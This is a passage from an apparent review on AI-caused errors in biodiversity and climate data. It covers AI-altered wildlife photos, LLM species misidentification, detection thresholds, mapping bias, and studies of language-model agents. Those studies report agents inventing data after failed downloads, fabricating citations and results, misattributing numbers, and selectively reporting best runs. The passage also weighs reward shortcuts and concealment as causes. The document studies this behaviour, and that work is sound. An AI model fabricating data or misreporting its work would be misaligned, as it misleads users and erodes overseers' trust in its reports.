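Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use. They flagged about 600 of those as fully generated, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. Lees's group found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library (which stores eBird's media) and the Brazilian site WikiAves.

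The count of 1,400 flagged images is probably too low because it includes only images that somebody noticed and reported. It may also leave out many edited photographs, because iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* limits flagging to images that are wholly or mostly artificial. The site replaces a flagged image with a notice and downgrades the record to "casual", which keeps it out of Research Grade. For a real photograph with misleading edits, iNaturalist instead asks users to vote on whether the evidence accurately depicts the organism. Some flags may be mistaken, as a forum participant suspects, so the true number could also be below 1,400.

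Estimating the real number requires knowing what share of AI images users catch. The forum thread includes a proposal for staff or supervised users to upload a limited number of generated images from designated test accounts and see how many reach Research Grade. If users flagged 20 out of 100 test images, for example, the 1,400 flags would suggest about 7,000 AI images in total. The estimate would be too low if the test images were easier to spot than the ones people usually upload.

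Even 7,000 altered images would be a tiny share of the archive, and more ordinary errors are much more common. iNaturalist estimated that about 350,000 observations combine photographs of unrelated subjects, after two of them turned up among the incorrect Research Grade records in an accuracy experiment. A few thousand altered images would hardly affect a study of when a common flower blooms across Europe. But the red-winged blackbird had no other records in that part of Brazil, so a single image would have been the only evidence that it occurred there.

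Tony Iwane, iNaturalist's director of community support and a co-author of the commentary, told the Guardian that most cases are unlikely to be malicious. iNaturalist's guidelines also ask users to assume that others mean well. If Iwane is right, many of these errors are preventable, because a photographer who didn't realise that the software had changed the bird can upload the original instead.

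### Species names from a language model

A real photograph can also be labelled with the wrong species. In May 2026, a community organisation in Colombia set up camera traps in a poorly surveyed dry forest and used ChatGPT to sort the pictures. For one sequence showing a small mammal, the prompt mentioned Colombia and described the animal's face, posture and tail. ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon whose known range ends in Panama. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes the case and then reports a large test.

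The test used 10,000 Research Grade photographs from iNaturalist, 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles, all of species that occur in Colombia. Paez Salamanca removed the file names and metadata, gave each picture to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and told the model that the animal had been seen in Colombia. The model had to give a family, genus and species for every picture and rate its confidence as high, medium or low.

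Accuracy depended heavily on how many photographs of a species exist on iNaturalist worldwide. For species at the 10th percentile, where about nine out of ten species had more photographs, accuracy estimated from the fitted curves was 6–12% in most groups and 41% in mammals. Accuracy was also low for recently described species. Some wrong answers were in the wrong class of animals, particularly for fishes and reptiles.

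A field team should expect different error rates from these, because the sampling gave obscure groups far more weight than a walk in the forest would, and GPT-5.2 was not allowed to say it didn't know. The instruction about Colombia may also have caused some errors, because photographs could come from anywhere in a species' range. The number of photographs on iNaturalist is only a proxy for what was in the training data. Still, the pattern is worrying for surveys of poorly known places, where rare and newly described species matter most.

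An invented species name is comparatively easy to catch because software can look it up in a list of accepted names. ChatGPT's answer in Colombia would have passed this check because *Bassariscus sumichrasti* is a real species, so catching that error requires a range map. Outdated names are also harder to catch than invented ones. In another sequence, ChatGPT gave a porcupine a name that was correct until 2025, when taxonomists split the species and described the Caribbean population as *Coendou vossi*. Public databases still contain the old name, so a lookup may well accept it.

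A similar problem probably arises when a modeller asks a language model for a fact such as the highest altitude at which a frog species breeds. That number may appear in only one old monograph. Kalai's theory predicts frequent errors on arbitrary facts of this kind, and there is no list of accepted values to check the answer against.

### From a recorded sound to a record

To look for her frogs, the ecologist could leave sound recorders in the forest instead of using photographs. Software divides the recordings into clips of a few seconds and gives each clip a score for every species it was trained to identify. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection of that species.

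Someone who knows the calls has to listen to a sample of clips at different scores to find out how often each score is correct, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the frog is calling. Suppose 40% of the clips with scores around 0.5 contain the frog, compared with 95% of those above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would then give fairly clean data but miss many faint or distant calls. Lowering it would catch more calls but also add false alarms. The right threshold depends on the purpose, since false alarms do little harm if an expert will check every detection but a lot if the detections go straight into a database.

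A threshold that works at one site may fail at another because the share of correct detections depends on how common the species is. Suppose software searches 100,000 audio clips for a frog's call, and 100 of the clips contain it. If the software detects the call in 90% of those clips and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others, it produces 90 true detections and about 100 false ones. At a site without the frog, the same number of clips would still produce about 100 detections, all false.

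False alarms also accumulate with recording time. If each clip from an empty site has a probability $f$ of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ clips is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.001$ and 1,000 clips, the chance of at least one false detection is about 63%. An ecologist who counts every site with a single detection as occupied would wrongly record frogs in most of the valleys that have none. Longer recording makes this error more likely unless she raises the detection threshold or has someone listen to the detections.

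Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, describe a similar problem with camera traps. A classifier that often misidentifies or misses animals, especially rare or nocturnal species, can substantially bias occupancy models, which estimate the share of sites where a species is present. Santoro and colleagues recommend including the quality and uncertainty of the classifications in the analysis.

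Some software also uses location to rule out unlikely species. *Integrating images, sounds, citizen science and AI to assess the biodiversity* explains that Merlin, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird identification app, filters its suggestions by place and date using eBird records. This should prevent many absurd records, such as a North American blackbird in the Amazon. It can't help distinguish similar species that live in the same area, and a strict filter could reject a correct identification of a bird that has expanded its range.

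People still need to check AI identifications, but fewer are able to do so. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* warns that ecologists have less and less field experience, so they may not always validate these identifications accurately.

### How a model fills the map

Suppose the ecologist now has 300 records of her frog, a few of them false. Her species distribution model compares the places where people found frogs with a sample of other places in the region. A simple version has the form

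$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bR + cT$$

where $R$ is rainfall, $T$ is temperature and $p$ is a suitability score between 0 and 1. The software chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to give high scores to the places with records and low scores to the others. It then calculates $p$ for every cell on the map, including basins that no biologist has ever visited. Real models often use more variables and more flexible curves, but they fill the gaps in the same way.

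The score is not the probability of finding a frog, because the records don't reveal where people looked and found nothing. The number of records from a place depends on both the animals and the observers:

$$\text{records} = \text{visits} \times \text{chance of a record per visit}$$

Paez Salamanca notes that iNaturalist's records cluster near roads, settlements, protected areas and tourist routes. A valley beside a road might get 100 visits, each with a 10% chance of a frog record, while a remote valley gets five visits, each with a 40% chance. The first would produce about ten records and the second about two. A model that uses only the records will rate the first valley's climate as much better for frogs, although the second valley is four times as good. Roads also tend to follow low ground, so the model may predict that warm valleys suit a mountain frog best.

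Modellers can reduce this bias by choosing comparison places in proportion to how often people visited them. Records of other amphibians are a reasonable guide to those visits, since someone who reported a toad would probably have reported the frog too if they had seen it. But if nobody has surveyed the high slopes, reweighting can't show whether the frog lives there.

A false record can affect much more of the map than the cell it falls in. Suppose all genuine records of a frog species come from places with average temperatures between 8 and 14 °C. The simplest kind of model marks everything within the observed range as suitable, so one misidentified frog at 20 °C would add every cell between 14 and 20 °C. A regression on 300 records would shift much less, but many rare species have only ten or twenty records. Modellers therefore often remove isolated outliers. This removes errors such as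 the blackbird in Brazil but leaves false records in places where the species could plausibly live.

The finished habitat map doesn't show which areas were surveyed. The model scores every cell with the same formula, so a cell with 20 frog records and a cell in an unvisited basin can both score 0.7 and get the same shade of green. The scores also change smoothly between areas, because rainfall and temperature do, so there is no visible edge where the surveys stopped. A separate map of survey effort, or of conditions unlike those at the surveyed sites, can mark where the scores have little data behind them, but someone has to make it and keep it with the habitat map.

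Faster publication leaves less time to correct mistakes. *A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data* (Ovaskainen, Winter and colleagues, 2026) shows that people in Finland who can't identify birds can still contribute to real-time predictions of where birds are. This greatly widens the pool of contributors, but these contributors may be unable to notice a wrong identification, so another part of the system has to check for errors.

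### When false records train the next model

Developers also use records to train the software that identifies later photographs and recordings. Merlin is trained on the Macaulay Library's archive, and iNaturalist releases a new image-recognition model every month or two. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) describes a version released on 7 January, which covers 112,613 taxa and uses data exported on 16 November. A false record could therefore be part of a working model within about seven weeks.

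A species enters iNaturalist's model once it has around 100 photographs from 60 observations. Ten wrong photographs would be a tenth of the material for a species that has only just qualified, but only 0.01% for one with 100,000 photographs. If the model learned the wrong features from those ten, it could suggest the same wrong name to the next observer. If the observer accepted it and another user agreed, the new record could also become training data. Species with few photographs and few experts are most at risk. Users' corrections help counter this, and iNaturalist sometimes removes a taxon from its model after such corrections.

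There is little evidence on the size of the effect. eBird states that the accuracy of uploaded media directly affects its identification tools, and The Next Web reports that manipulated images can degrade such tools, but neither gives a figure. Errors grew exponentially in Aithal's experiment, but each of those models learned from the previous model's images, whereas iNaturalist and eBird keep receiving huge numbers of genuine photographs. Errors should therefore build up much more slowly there, if at all.

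Developers could measure the effect on a private copy of the archive. They would add AI-edited photographs to the training data for some species, making up perhaps 1%, 5% and 10% of it, retrain the model each time, and test it on specimens that experts had identified by physical examination. They would have to report the results for each species, because even a complete failure on a hundred rare frog species would lower average accuracy across 112,613 taxa by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

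## When do language-model agents make up scientific data?

An ecologist who wants climate data for her frog model can ask an agent to find the archive, download the files and write the analysis. If a step fails, the agent should report it, but some agents have invented the missing values and carried on.

Kuznetsov and colleagues describe several such cases in their catalogue of incidents from four systems they built between 2023 and 2026. Besides CMIP-Forge, these are ClimSight, which answers questions about the climate of a particular place; a later version of ClimSight, which uses several agents to assess climate risks; and PANGAEA-GPT, which searches an archive of environmental datasets. The group doesn't name the language models involved, but describes them as the leading models of the time.

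### When a download fails

In two of the systems, agents that could not download climate-model output generated random numbers and stored them in variables named as if they held real output. Later steps usually identify data by variable name, so they would treat the numbers as real. The group has since added an automatic check that stops any program containing this pattern and has already caught real cases.

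Another agent tried several ways to access a cloud archive. The last one led to a payment step that only a human could complete, and the agent then made up the fields it could not download. Nobody noticed until a person read its final answer.

While developing the risk-analysis system, the group also found made-up climatologies (tables of a place's average climate). The system had given them high confidence ratings and cited real datasets unrelated to the numbers. A reader who looked up the citation would have found a real dataset and might have trusted the table more.

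Citations can be false in a similar way. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) appeared in none of the search results the agent received. Some had formatting errors that suggest the model recalled them from its training data. Presenting a recalled DOI as a search result is fabrication, even if the DOI belongs to a real publication.

Sometimes the surrounding software hides a failure from the language model. In the session with the empty data table, the program had continued after a failed download. The user saw no warning, and only the session log showed that the model's answer was not based on any climate data. In another case, an update broke ClimSight's literature search. The software recorded each crash as "no relevant documents found", so the system answered without any literature. The group found 28 identical errors when it reviewed the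 logs.

An empty result can also mislead, even when no software has crashed. ClimSight looked up past disasters for a coastal city prone to storm surges and found none, because the source had not linked its records to that location. A resident who reads "no disasters recorded for this location" may conclude that the city is safe.

These cases show that agents fabricate data in real use but, as Kuznetsov and colleagues warn, they don't show how often. One entry can cover many failures, such as the 28 search errors, and the records are uneven. CMIP-Forge has 260 transcripts, while ClimSight kept few formal logs for most of its history.

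### Real data with the wrong description

Many entries in the catalogue describe real data that did not match the request. A search for an Antarctic ice core returned one from Greenland as the top result. A request for ocean measurements from 2019 returned good measurements from 2006. In a search for underwater sound recordings from the Pacific, 26 of the 28 results came from the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. PANGAEA-GPT had correctly translated the request into the technical term "passive acoustic monitoring", so the list looked as if an expert had compiled it.

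Stored copies of earlier downloads caused similar errors. One program labelled its saved files by variable, years and region but not by month. It later used a June–August file to answer a request for the whole year, and the incomplete record became the baseline for comparing several climate models. Suppose the ecologist's basin gets 200 mm of rain in each summer month and 20 mm in each of the other nine. The true monthly average is 65 mm, but the summer file gives 200 mm. Another program rounded the coordinates in its file labels, so two nearby regions could have the same label, and a request for the second region returned data for the first.

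If an agent returns real measurements or simulation output for the wrong place or time, it has made a silent error rather than fabricated data. Checking whether the values are realistic would not expose the error, so the user has to compare the dates and coordinates in the file with her request.

Invented names are easier to catch. When an agent lacked the exact name of a climate model or simulation, it often made up a plausible one. CMIP-Forge now checks every name against the archive's official list before searching.

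### Writing code or choosing tested tools

Zhou and colleagues tested how an agent's freedom affects its errors in a controlled experiment that gave six language models seven tasks in hydrology, the study of water on land. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4. The simplest task was a three-step summary of river flow, and the most complex was a 23-step comparison of simulated and observed water cycles in six basins.

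In one condition, the model received a description of the data and wrote a complete Python script. In the other, it could only choose from 24 tools that experts had tested and specify how to connect them. The tools handled details such as converting units and weighting grid cells by area. Each model attempted each task four times, which gave 168 runs per condition.

Zhou's group also tested a common way of fixing scripts. Whenever a run crashed, they sent the error message back to the model and let it try again, up to three times. The results were:

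| Outcome | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs | Tested tools, first attempt | Tested tools, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

The tools raised the success rate on the first attempt from about 5% to 82%. Repairs made the models' own scripts less likely to crash, but they produced 39 new results that were plausible and wrong and only six that were correct. The three strongest models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) produced 26 of the 39 wrong results.

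Users normally discard crashes and visibly wrong results, so their main concern is how many of the remaining results are wrong. With the models' own code, 27 of 36 remaining results (75%) were wrong on the first attempt, and 66 of 81 (81%) were wrong after repairs. With the tools, about 5% were wrong in both cases. Repairs help little because error messages can reveal some mistakes, such as a misread calendar, but a script that averages the wrong cells produces no message.

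The models also tended to make the same mistakes. In the simplest task, five of the six averaged daily river flow into monthly values before calculating the extremes. If a river carries 3,000 cubic metres per second on one day and 500 on the other 29 days of the month, the monthly average is about 583, so the flood disappears from the data. Asking a second model to repeat the analysis would probably not have revealed the problem.

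Giving agents tested tools does not prevent every error. All eight plausible but wrong results in the tool condition came from o4-mini. In all four of its attempts at the water-balance task, it entered the period 1985–1989 as a list of two years, so the tool used only those two years.

The size of the difference depends partly on the grading. A run counted as correct only if its numbers matched a hand-made reference to the last bit. A model that chooses the right tools can meet this standard, while a sound script written from scratch may give slightly different numbers because it does the steps in another order. But 24 of the 27 plausible but wrong results on the first attempt came from errors in units, weighting or method, so rounding can explain few of them. The models also wrote each script without inspecting the data first, whereas a full agent could have inspected it. The study is a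 preprint on one kind of analysis, and the 5% success rate may not apply to newer models or other tasks.

### The right tool with the wrong settings

A broader benchmark gives agents both tools and the freedom to explore. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, assembled 403 tasks that combine weather data, satellite images, maps and simulations. An agent has access to 77 tools and must return its answers as numbers in a fixed format. An answer $\hat{y}$ is acceptable if

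$$|\hat{y}-y| \le \max(\tau_{\text{abs}},\ \tau_{\text{rel}}|y|,\ f)$$

where $y$ is the reference value, $\tau_{\text{abs}}$ is an absolute tolerance, $\tau_{\text{rel}}$ is a relative one and $f$ is a minimum set for that kind of quantity. For example, if the reference is 140 mm of rain and the three tolerances are 5 mm, 5% and 1 mm, the largest allowed error is 7 mm. Any answer from 133 to 147 mm would pass.

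The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.9% on this measure. GPT-5.5 scored 21.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 13.2% and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, 5.9%.

The abstract of *TerraBench* states that over 84% of numerical answers fell outside the tolerance for every model, but the detailed results show that this is a share of failed tasks, not of all answers. Among the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, 84.6% involved a number outside the tolerance, and the share was higher for the other models analysed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 22.9% score implies that about 77% of all its answers missed.

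Agents were better at choosing tools than at using them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.2 out of 100 on a combined measure of how well it chose, ordered and used the tools. Wrong settings, such as the wrong region or period, were among the most common faults for every model. A rainfall tool given the wrong coordinates returns a real value for another place, much like the search that returned a Greenland ice core.

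The scores do not measure fabrication, because a missing or unreadable answer also counts as a miss. Some models often failed to follow the required format, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 85.1% of the tasks it failed. *TerraBench* contains one hint of made-up results. Many tasks require a simulation, such as of crop growth or traffic, but only about 0.28% of GPT-5.5's tool calls used a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues infer that many models go straight to writing an answer. They could measure fabrication by counting the answers to simulation tasks that came from runs in which the agent never started a simulation.

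### Invented results or misplaced ones?

Research on agents that write whole papers comes closer to measuring fabrication. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 machine-learning research tasks and tested agents on each stage, from the first idea to the finished paper. They report that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. As in the climate systems, the agents often invented results after their code failed to run.

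The experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They covered only ten hand-picked tasks. If eight out of ten runs go wrong, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The category also includes both invented results and real but unsound experiments. The 80% is a reason to check an agent's results, but it is not an estimate of how often a current agent would invent rainfall data for the ecologist.

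In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate invented numbers from misplaced ones. They used the files from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted 15 papers. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

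GPT-6 Astra judged the research integrity of the 135 papers and passed only 21. It had written 11 of those 21 itself, so Alfaqeeh's group had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135. The two judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order, but Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed six, so the number of papers that fail depends heavily on the judge.

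Most of the failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the agent had run 320, according to the logs. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. In 52% of cases, the work failed the judge's check that the paper matched the code, while only 1% failed the check for results typed directly into the code.

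Alfaqeeh's group labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out where unsupported numbers came from. They found that 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, and 53 had no proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared elsewhere in the files, attached to a different experiment or statistic, and six had no source. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than absent from the files. The share of unsupported numbers in the sample is not an overall error rate, because the group deliberately included many numbers that an automatic check had already traced.

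Some of the mix-ups would be easy to make. One paper reported a standard deviation as if it were an error score, and another credited a new method with the score of the method it was supposed to improve on. An agent working with the frog data could make a similar mistake by running a habitat model for two basins and reporting the first basin's accuracy for the second.

The 81% may overstate misattribution, because some of the 47 numbers could be inventions that match something in the files by chance. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations. The only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The agent might have copied the wrong line, but it might equally have made up the number. Alfaqeeh's group found that chance matches are common. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to make the values certainly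 wrong, about 88% still matched something in the files.

A number with no source in the agent's files may still be legitimate. The agent could have calculated it while writing and not saved the result, or taken it from an earlier publication. But an agent can fabricate a result using a number that is in its files. For example, it might never run its new method and report the old method's score under the new name. This counts as fabrication here because the reported run never took place.

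### Ignorance, a learned shortcut or concealment

Readers can't tell from a false table alone why the agent produced it. The agent may not have known that the data were missing, or it may have learned in training that a complete table scores better than an admission of failure. It may also have recognised that the table was false and hidden this from the user. These explanations predict different behaviour, so researchers can test them without settling whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense. "Knowing" about the failure can mean that the model received information about it and that this information influenced what it wrote.

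If a model makes up data because it lacks information, clear information should fix the problem. It did when Zhou's group was developing its tools. The group's catalogue listed several datasets for evapotranspiration, the water that returns to the air from soil and plants, but didn't name the variable inside each file. Every model the group tested guessed the wrong name. When the group listed a single dataset and stated the variable's name, all the models got it right. Missing information is also the simplest explanation for the answers ClimSight wrote after its literature search broke, because the software had reported a crash as an empty result.

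Ignorance explains the random numbers less well, because those agents wrote code to generate them after a download failed. Even so, the agents may not have intended to deceive anyone. Programmers often test a script with dummy data before the real data arrive, and an agent could do the same and then lose track of the substitution over a long session. There might be evidence of this in the log if the agent described the numbers as temporary in an early comment and later treated them as real.

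If models learn to fabricate data as a shortcut to reward, how often they do it should depend on how developers score them in training. When an honest report of failure gets no credit, fabricating a result can raise the score, just as guessing can on a test marked only right or wrong. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with this scoring and another with credit for reporting failure, then asking both for data that do not exist. If the first copy fabricated more often, the scoring would be a likely cause. The fabricated results in *MLR-Bench* fit this explanation because they often followed failed runs, but dummy data left in by mistake would produce the same pattern.

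Showing that an agent concealed a failure requires stronger evidence. The log would have to show that the agent received information about the failure, and the final report would have to contradict or omit that information. It would also help to know whether the agent reports more honestly when it expects someone to check the files, since a careless agent should make about as many errors either way.

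Two cases in the climate catalogue show why omissions are hard to interpret. In one, an agent lost access to a high-resolution climate model, used another version and recorded the change in its log. In the other, the group had selected ten models for a regional study, including three high-resolution ones that represented the mountains better. A later session replaced those three with coarser versions but still presented the result as the ten selected models, and its footnotes mentioned only smaller substitutions. One session chose the models and another downloaded them, so the reason for the choice may have been lost in between, although the omission could look like selective disclosure.

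The clearest sign that agents are aware of what they are doing comes from another benchmark, InnovationEval (2026), which Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. Its agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Without this improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. The results were real but misleading, because the best of many noisy results usually overstates how well a method works.

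An agent's awareness of a practice does not prove that it meant to mislead, and some of the agents briefly disclosed the practice. But the case shows that intent can be hard to judge from the finished paper and its result files, so the low rate of selective reporting that the judge recorded in *Into the Unknown*, about 5%, may be an underestimate. A transcript with no mention of deception doesn't rule it out either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer, and a 2023 experiment showing that language models can strategically misreport their own actions under pressure.

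The evidence supports ignorance as the explanation for some of the Earth-science cases and is compatible with a learned shortcut in others. No incident in the catalogue proves that a system knowingly concealed anything.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, might also affect honesty. Published climate analyses rarely mention failed downloads, so a model fine-tuned on thousands of them could learn to answer every request with a complete table. The experiments by Zhou's, Nguyen's, Chen's and Alfaqeeh's groups did not compare models before and after such training, so they cannot show whether this happens. To test it directly, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on complete analyses only, and another on a mixture that includes honest reports of missing data. They could then ask both copies and the original model for rainfall from a station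 that never existed. They could also ask questions outside climate science to see whether any loss of honesty had spread to other subjects.

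## Why do experts miss these errors?

ClimSight listed wildlife from the wrong places for more than two years, and its answers repeatedly passed review. The reviews were casual, but a more careful reader would also have had trouble spotting the errors. People usually check a value against a measurement, a score or a rule they know, and they often have no reliable one for AI output.

### The reference is often the training data

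Nobody can look up the true rainfall for 2080 or for a basin without gauges. Rathkopf notes that people spot a six-fingered hand because hands are familiar, but scientists use generative models at the frontiers of knowledge, where little is familiar. He also mentions medical-imaging models that added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone. A doctor who doubts such a line can take another X-ray, but an ecologist can't go back and measure last July's rain.

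Researchers often use a reanalysis, such as ERA5, as the reference. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of ten AI weather models, and ERA5 is the main source for all ten. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, allows the AI part of each model to train only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014, and the organisers score all output against ERA5. Using the same dataset makes the comparison fairer, and the test years 2015–2024 show how well each model performs on data outside its training set. But scoring against ERA5 can't reveal errors in ERA5 itself, and the organisers acknowledge that observations constrain its rainfall and some of its climate trends poorly.

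If ERA5 gives 210 mm of July rain for the frogs' basin and the true figure is 140 mm, an AI model that has learned the bias might predict 205 mm while a physics-based model predicts 150 mm. Measured against ERA5, the AI model is off by 5 mm and the physics-based model by 60 mm, but their real errors are 65 mm and 10 mm.

The choice of reference data also affected the results of the record-heat tests by Wessel and colleagues. The GenCast version trained only on ERA5 missed far fewer records than ECMWF's ensemble when ERA5 was the reference, but about as many when the reference was ECMWF's own starting states.

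A second reference is useful but may not be independent of the first. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports broadly consistent results whether it uses ERA5 or ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather as the reference. However, ERA5 relies on an earlier version of ECMWF's forecasting model, so the two references could share errors. The paper acknowledges that both contain errors and that its scores do not account for them.

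### Eighty million numbers at a time

ERA5's usual grid has a point every quarter of a degree. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) gives its size as 721 by 1,440, or 1,038,240 points. A model that predicts six quantities at 13 heights and a few more at the surface has about 80 variables, so its forecast for a single moment contains about 83 million numbers. Reading them at one per second without a break would take more than two and a half years.

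Maps are quicker to read, but there are too many of them. An ensemble of 50 forecasts with 30 time steps each would produce 120,000 maps, and viewing them all at ten seconds per map would take eight working weeks. People therefore inspect a small selection and rely on averages for the rest. If the frogs' basin covers 20 grid points and each has 70 mm too much rain, the simple average over the whole grid rises by only about 0.001 mm.

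Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an error that would be easy to overlook. An agent comparing a climate model with a reanalysis needed a land mask, a map of which cells count as land, for the reanalysis. It used the climate model's mask instead, which distorted the comparison along complicated coastlines. Most cells are far from any coast, so a global map would have looked much the same with the correct mask. The agent disclosed the shortcut in a code comment, but someone looking only at the map would not see it.

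### Scores that favour a blur

An average score can even favour the less realistic forecast. Imagine ten valleys in a row and a storm that drops 40 mm of rain on the fourth:

| Forecast | Predicted rain | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic storm, slightly misplaced | 40 mm in the fifth valley only | 3,200 |
| No storm | 0 mm everywhere | 1,600 |
| Blur | 4 mm everywhere | 1,440 |

The forecast with the misplaced storm has the worst score, although it is the only one that predicts a downpour. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that squared error penalizes such a forecast once for missing the storm where it happened and again for predicting one where it didn't.

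The paper analyses the problem with a simple statistical model. The true value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is then

$$1 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma$$

which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. If a forecast of small showers has a correlation of only 0.3 with the real ones, the best score goes to a forecast with 30% of their real variability. Its error is 0.91. A forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1.4, while predicting zero everywhere gives 1. An energy spectrum would expose the blur, but someone who sees only the average error has no reason to ask for one.

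The effect is easy to see in photographs. In *Photographic Visualization of Weather Forecasts with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Sigg, Cavallaro and colleagues (2022) trained networks to turn a weather forecast into the picture a Swiss webcam would take. When they scored the pictures pixel by pixel, the ground and the light matched well, but the sky was mostly uniform because the forecast did not determine where each cloud would be. They got realistic clouds by training each network against a second one, which was trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

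People who look at maps may prefer the model with worse scores. In *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), 56 forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, ranked short-range rain forecasts by accuracy and value. They put the generative model first in 88–89% of cases, and some praised its detail. Forecasters evidently find such maps useful, but their preference doesn't show that each shower is in the right place.

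### Rules that the files leave out

An expert can also miss an error because finding it requires a rule that the data files don't contain. That was the trouble when a program from Kuznetsov's group subtracted a reanalysis from a climate projection. The mistake is easier to see in symbols. Let $P_1$ be the real rainfall today and $P_2$ the real rainfall in the future, and let the climate model be wrong by a constant amount $b$. Subtracting an accurate reanalysis from the projection gives

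$$(P_2 + b) - P_1 = (P_2 - P_1) + b$$

so the whole bias ends up in the supposed climate change. The standard method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past:

$$(P_2 + b) - (P_1 + b) = P_2 - P_1$$

For example, if true July rainfall falls from 140 to 135 mm and the model is always 20 mm too dry, the first method gives a drop of 25 mm (from 140 to 115) and the second a drop of 5 mm (from 120 to 115). The second method works only if the bias stays about the same in the new climate.

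This rule is textbook knowledge, but neither dataset included it. Readers couldn't tell from the finished map alone which baseline the program had used, though a reviewer with the code could. The ecologist might not know the rule, and a climate modeller who does might never see her map.

One AI agent began ranking climate simulations by how well each year matched reanalysis data. A free-running simulation has its own sequence of warm and cool years, so this method penalises good models for chance differences. A review step caught the mistake.

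The cells of a regular latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. The regions beyond 60 degrees north and south cover about 13% of the Earth but contain a third of the grid's rows, so a simple average gives them far too much weight, and the program that calculates it will not report an error.

Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, only 8% of which stated limits on how far the data generalise. Better documentation would help people as well as agents, but it may not be enough. GPT-5 had a description of the data when it wrote the script that ignored how much of each coastal cell was land. The script even found the variable for cell area.

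### When the text explains the error away

Another ClimSight bug involved longitude. Some datasets count longitude from −180 to 180 degrees, with negative values west of Greenwich, while others count from 0 to 360. ClimSight used longitudes from the first system to search a grid that used the second. Denver, at 105 degrees west, is −105 in the first system and 255 in the second. The grid longitude nearest to −105 would be 0, so a query for Denver would return data from around the east coast of Spain.

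The bug affected the entire Western Hemisphere for about fourteen months. ClimSight blended the values from nearby cells as if they surrounded the user. The resulting temperatures were plausible because, for example, Denver and eastern Spain both have hot summers and cooler winters. Nothing crashed, and Kuznetsov's group eventually found the bug by inspection.

The coordinate swap in the wildlife search lasted even longer, though it left a more obvious clue. For Berlin, at 52.5 degrees north and 13.4 degrees east, the swap gives a point in the sea off Yemen. A deep-sea fish in an answer about an inland garden should have made a reader suspicious, but the language model's text presented the fish as information about the garden. The group found this bug by inspecting the code.

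Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that fluent explanations cause people to miss errors in spot checks. The fish example supports this, but the longitude bug shows that people can also miss wrong but plausible numbers when there is no explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers could give some reviewers a faulty species list with an explanation and others the same list without one, then compare how many in each group notice the error.

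### How well can specialists recognise generated images?

Experiments on generated images give some idea of how well trained people can spot them. The *hit rate* is the share of generated images that people identify as generated, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of real images that they mistake for generated ones. Someone who is guessing will have about the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

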